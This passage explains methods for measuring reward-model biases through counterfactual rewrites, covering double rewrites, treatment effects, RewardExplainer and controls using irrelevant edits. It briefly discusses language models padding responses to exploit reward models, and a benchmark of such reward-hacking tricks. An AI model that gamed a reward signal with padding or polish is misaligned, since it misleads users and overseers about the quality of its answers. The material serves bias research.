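In tests on real reward models, Reber and colleagues found that the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates, while those for sentiment were smaller. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also publish length rewrites of eight randomly chosen answers. ArmoRM scores the longer version 0.019 higher on average when the originals are compared with one rewrite, but only 0.002 higher when the two rewrites are compared. Most of the apparent reward for length in these answers therefore disappears with the second rewrite, though eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect.

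When the estimated effect is small, attempts to correct the bias also appear less successful. The reward model OffsetBias was designed to avoid several supposed biases of FsfairX, including length. It improved on FsfairX less by the double-rewrite estimate than by the naive one, and it may have begun to penalize complexity.

Later studies don't establish that the apparent preference for longer responses is an artefact. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to test four newer reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models preferred the more verbose version 60.1 percent of the time. But in the paper's example, the verbose version of a sentence about exercise also mentions jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, so a reader might reasonably prefer it for the detail.

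School mathematics allows a stricter comparison, because a solution can become longer without becoming more correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model write correct solutions (171 words on average), wrong ones of similar length (184) and verbose versions of the correct ones (477). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is verbose. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution more often when it was verbose. Several newer models chose it less often, so they penalize length. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected.

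The direction of the bias therefore varies between reward models, and a naive estimate is a poor way to find it. Reber and colleagues also leave open how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects the behaviour of a language model trained with it.

### Long responses, short responses and all responses

An average effect also depends on which responses it covers. In causal inference, the average effect on responses that already have the attribute is called the average treatment effect on the treated, and the average effect on responses that lack it is called the average treatment effect on the untreated. The average treatment effect covers both groups, weighted by their sizes. Reber and colleagues estimate all three and find that they can differ substantially.

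They differ in the first invented reward model, for example, because length adds 4 points to a correct response and only 1 to a wrong one. Suppose again that half of the responses are long, and that 80 percent of the long ones and 20 percent of the short ones are correct.

| Measure | Value of length |
|---|---|
| Difference in averages (naive) | 4.6 |
| Effect on long responses | 3.4 |
| Effect on short responses | 1.6 |
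| Effect on all responses | 2.5 |

Long responses are mostly correct, so length is worth more to them on average than it would be to the short ones.

The naive 4.6-point difference splits in the same way as a wage gap, and choosing between the two length effects means choosing a reference group. If length accounts for 3.4 points, the other 1.2 come from long responses being correct more often, with correctness valued at the 2 points it adds to a short response. If length accounts for 1.6 points, the other 3.0 come from the same difference in correctness, valued at the 5 points it adds to a long response.

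Measuring how length affects the reward for short responses helps predict whether a language model will pad them to gain reward, while measuring it for existing long responses shows how much of their reward comes from their length.

### When rewriting errors interact with the attribute

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one. The second is that the effect of these changes on the reward does not depend on the attribute, so fixing a typo must change the reward by the same amount in a long text as in a short one.

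The invented reward model violates the second assumption. Suppose the rewriter corrects any wrong answer, whether it is lengthening or shortening the response. The original response is short and wrong and scores 0. The first rewrite is long and correct and scores 6, and the second is short and correct and scores 2. Length appears to add 6 points if we compare the original with the first rewrite, and 4 if we compare the two rewrites. Lengthening the original without correcting it would have added only 1.

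The double rewrite measures the value of length in a correct response, because the rewriter has already corrected both versions. It would put that value at 4 points for every response in the collection, although the true average is 2.5, and the difference between long and short responses would disappear. Similarly, if a reward model gives more reward for length or confidence in polished text, the method would report the value of those attributes in text as polished as GPT-4o's.

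The first assumption can fail too. GPT-4o rewrote a list of what a criminal justice degree offers to be more negative, and the new list described what the degree is "unable to" do. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the list positive again. Comparing the two rewrites attributes the 0.070-point difference to sentiment, but the negative version presumably also contains false statements about the degree. The second rewrite can't cancel these errors because they appear only in the negative version.

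Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions, meant to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all. If the assumptions fail, the estimate may still be close, but the proof does not guarantee it.

### Explaining a single preference

An average effect over thousands of responses can't show why one answer beat another. Jiang and colleagues addressed that question in 2024 by rewriting the two responses along a fixed list of 15 attributes:

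- manner: appropriateness, assertiveness, engagement and neutrality
- readability: clarity, coherence, complexity and verbosity
- content: correctness, helpfulness, informativeness and relevance
- caution: harmlessness, sensitivity about private information, and whether the response avoids answering

The list of attributes was built by asking GPT-4o what might explain the preferences in the test pairs, merging similar suggestions, and comparing the result with attributes in existing datasets.

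For each attribute, GPT-4o first picks out the relevant words in a response. It then rewrites the response based on those words, making the preferred response worse on that attribute or the rejected one better. This gives 30 rewrites for each pair, and the reward model compares each one with the other original response. A rewrite that flips the preference is called a counterfactual explanation, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual explanation. In the example about school exams, encouraging cheating produced a counterfactual, and vagueness produced a semifactual.

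The method can show that two reward models prefer the same response for different reasons. In one pair, one response refused to identify the owner of a phone number and the other tried to help. Two small reward models both preferred the refusal. The first model's preference flipped when the refusal became less polite, less relevant or less assertive, or when it touched on private information. Of the five changes that lowered the second model's score most, only those to sensitivity and informativeness flipped its preference. The second model's preference therefore seems to have depended more on privacy.

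Whether an edit reverses the reward model's preference depends on the gap between the two responses' scores as well as on the attribute changed. An edit that lowers a score by 2 points reverses a lead of 1 point but not a lead of 3. An attribute can therefore look unimportant only because the two scores were far apart. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that semifactuals, the edits that leave the preference unchanged, include both edits that narrowed the gap and edits that widened it.

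The ranking of attributes also depends on which response GPT-4o rewrites. For each of three reward models and three datasets, Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by how often they flipped preferences, once for rewrites of preferred responses and once for rewrites of rejected ones. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. A reward model may respond to making a good answer less clear but not to making a bad answer clearer, or the reverse.

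The rewriting instructions tell GPT-4o to change one attribute, but also to make the rewritten response better or worse than the response it is compared with. GPT-4o may therefore change other things too in order to reverse the ranking, and the attribute's measured effect will then include the effects of those changes.

### Reasons that a model proposes and tests

A fixed list of attributes can't reveal a reason that nobody thought to include. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and repeatedly refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing, an attribute missing from the list of 15.

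RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a language model to write its own reasons for each pair. A typical reason is that the winning response "directly answers the question before providing additional context". Training has two stages. In the first, a small language model learns from 4,825 pairs for which GPT-4o has suggested reasons. These suggestions only have to sound plausible. In the second, the reward model's own scores decide which reasons are good:

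1. The explainer writes four sets of candidate reasons for each of 4,000 pairs.
2. Another language model adds the behaviour named in each reason to the losing response, and removes it from the winning one.
3. The reward model scores the edited responses. The addition succeeds if the losing response's score rises, and the removal succeeds if the winning response's score falls.
4. Reasons that succeed both ways become preferred examples and an equal number of the others become rejected ones. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write reasons like the preferred ones.

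To keep the edits small, a language model first checks that the winning response shows the behaviour more clearly than the losing one, and copies out phrases of at most five words for the editor to work around. Two AI judges gave the resulting edits average scores above 9 on a scale from 1 to 10. Simply asking the editor to add or remove the behaviour scored almost as well for additions, but averaged only about 8 for removals.

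He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new pairs, with three reasons for each. The success rates given earlier (65 percent for additions, 59 percent for removals and 48 percent both ways) came from the best version on FsfairX. The next table shows the share of reasons that worked both ways for three reward models. Its last two columns use the same small explainer, Qwen3-4B.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | After the first stage | After the second stage |
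|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

After the first stage, the explainer was no better than GPT-4o, whose reasons it had learned to imitate. The second stage, in which it learned from the reward model's scores, improved it on every reward model.

A reason can describe a real difference between two responses without being a cause of the preference. In another test, an AI judge saw one reason and the two responses, and picked the response that fitted the reason better. For FsfairX, it picked the winning response 91.6 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate at which reasons passed both edits.

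### How often an irrelevant edit would succeed

If edits moved the score up or down at random, half of the additions and half of the removals would succeed, and about a quarter of the reasons would succeed both ways. The trained explainer does well by that standard, but contrastive explanations fall short of it. The best success rate for additions, 65.33 percent, is 588 out of 900, and the explainer wrote 900 reasons in total, so reasons that failed the initial check and never led to an edit probably count as failures. If so, part of the shortfall arises because an attribute from the fixed list didn't distinguish the two responses, not because the reward model ignored it.

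Real edits may also move scores systematically, since a reward model might favour almost any text that a capable language model has just revised. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a comparison with irrelevant edits can matter. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without that comparison, the first figure would have looked like evidence of sensitivity to gender.

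They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. Earlier researchers had reported effects of gender and writing style on a medical benchmark, but only 5 of 120 tests on it remained significant after this comparison. The comparison still detected a clear gender bias when language models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. In the double rewrite, the second rewrite serves a similar purpose to the paraphrase, because it has passed through the same rewriter. He and colleagues made untargeted edits when checking the quality of their rewrites, but their main comparison gives success rates only for targeted edits.

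### Direction without size

The success rates don't reflect how far the score moved, so a rise of 0.01 points counts as much as a rise of 5. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the reason given for the preference was that the winning response asked the user which kind of wave they meant. Adding such a question to the losing response raised its score by 2.47 points, and removing it from the winning response lowered that score by 0.31. Both count as successes, although the first effect is about eight times as large. The added question also replaced an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, so some of the 2.47 points may come from removing the irrelevant question.

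The separate effects also do not have to add up to the margin. In one example, a user asked whether a MacBook has three or four legs. RM-Mistral gave 3.61 points to a response explaining that a MacBook is a laptop and has no legs, and −3.13 to one saying that it typically has four, a margin of 6.73 points. All three of the explainer's reasons passed both tests.

| Reason | Added to the losing response | Removed from the winning response |
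|---|---|---|
| Explains what the object is before answering | +1.46 | −2.29 |
| Clarifies the context to avoid misunderstanding | +5.56 | −0.33 |
| Describes the object's physical structure | +5.73 | −0.69 |
| Total | +12.76 | −3.31 |

The effects of the additions total nearly twice the margin, and those of the removals total about half of it. The reasons overlap, since describing a MacBook's flat base and hinged screen also explains what it is. Adding any one of them to the losing response may therefore provide much of the gain that the others would, while removing one from the winning response leaves the others in place. Backup parts in a network produce the same pattern under activation patching.

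The four pairs that He and colleagues publish with complete results have no consistent pattern.

| Question | Margin | Total of additions | Total of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which animals are predators or prey | 3.68 | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| How many legs a MacBook has | 6.73 | 12.76 | 3.31 |
| What colour red and blue make | 1.14 | 1.86 | 6.33 |
| Solving an equation for v | 2.42 | 2.83 | 5.06 |

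Either column could be scaled to match the margin, but the shares would differ. In the MacBook pair, the first reason would get 11 percent of the margin if the additions were scaled and 69 percent if the removals were. To turn the edits into a decomposition, an analyst would have to apply them in combination and either choose an order or average over the orders, as the Shapley value does. Each further edit could introduce more unintended changes.

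Some repairs to a reward model require knowing which behaviours it overvalues, but not how many points of any margin they account for. He and colleagues looked for reasons that passed both tests in pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. They inserted the behaviours named in those reasons, such as padding or overly polished language, into rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep scoring those responses below the preferred ones. FsfairX's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 77.8 percent, compared with 74.8 percent after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Skywork-Reward-V2, which started at 76.9 percent, gained only about a point from either kind of training.

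### The instruction defines the attribute

An instruction to make a response "more helpful" leaves the rewriter to decide what helpfulness is. The rewriter might correct an error, soften the tone or answer a question that the original had avoided. Each change could affect the score differently, but all would count as "helpfulness" in the results. Reber and colleagues compare this instruction with a longer one that also asks for additional relevant information or clarification. The longer instruction is clearer, but using it measures the effect of adding information rather than helpfulness in general.

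Yang and colleagues call this kind of rewrite an ill-defined intervention, because many different rewrites could fit the attribute's name. Even a precisely defined attribute has to be worded somehow, and the reward model may respond to the wording. Two of the remedies they take from causal inference are to specify the change more exactly and to make it in several ways and check that the effect stays similar. For instance, an analyst could use five different instructions for changing helpfulness and report the range of effects.

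Some attribute definitions could call for opposite changes. Jiang and colleagues define verbosity as how many relevant details a response includes and whether it is too long, so one rewriter could improve a response on verbosity by adding details and another by cutting it. The instruction to make a text longer and "change nothing else" is also impossible to follow literally, even though length seems easier to define, because extra words change the content.

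An attribute may also not apply to a particular text. For example, GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading the rewrites, and advise revising the instruction until the rewrites change the intended attribute. The measurement therefore depends partly on the analyst's judgement, since no test can establish that a rewrite is the correct counterfactual.

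The clearest results come from edits that leave little doubt about what changed. Jiang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often made a polite reply such as "What do you mean?" less appropriate by inserting "the hell". They collected 110 such pairs and counted how often each reward model preferred the rude version. Three small models did so in 51 to 75 percent of cases, and two larger ones in 30 and 15 percent. This is much weaker evidence about how the models treat disrespect in general than about how they treat this phrase.
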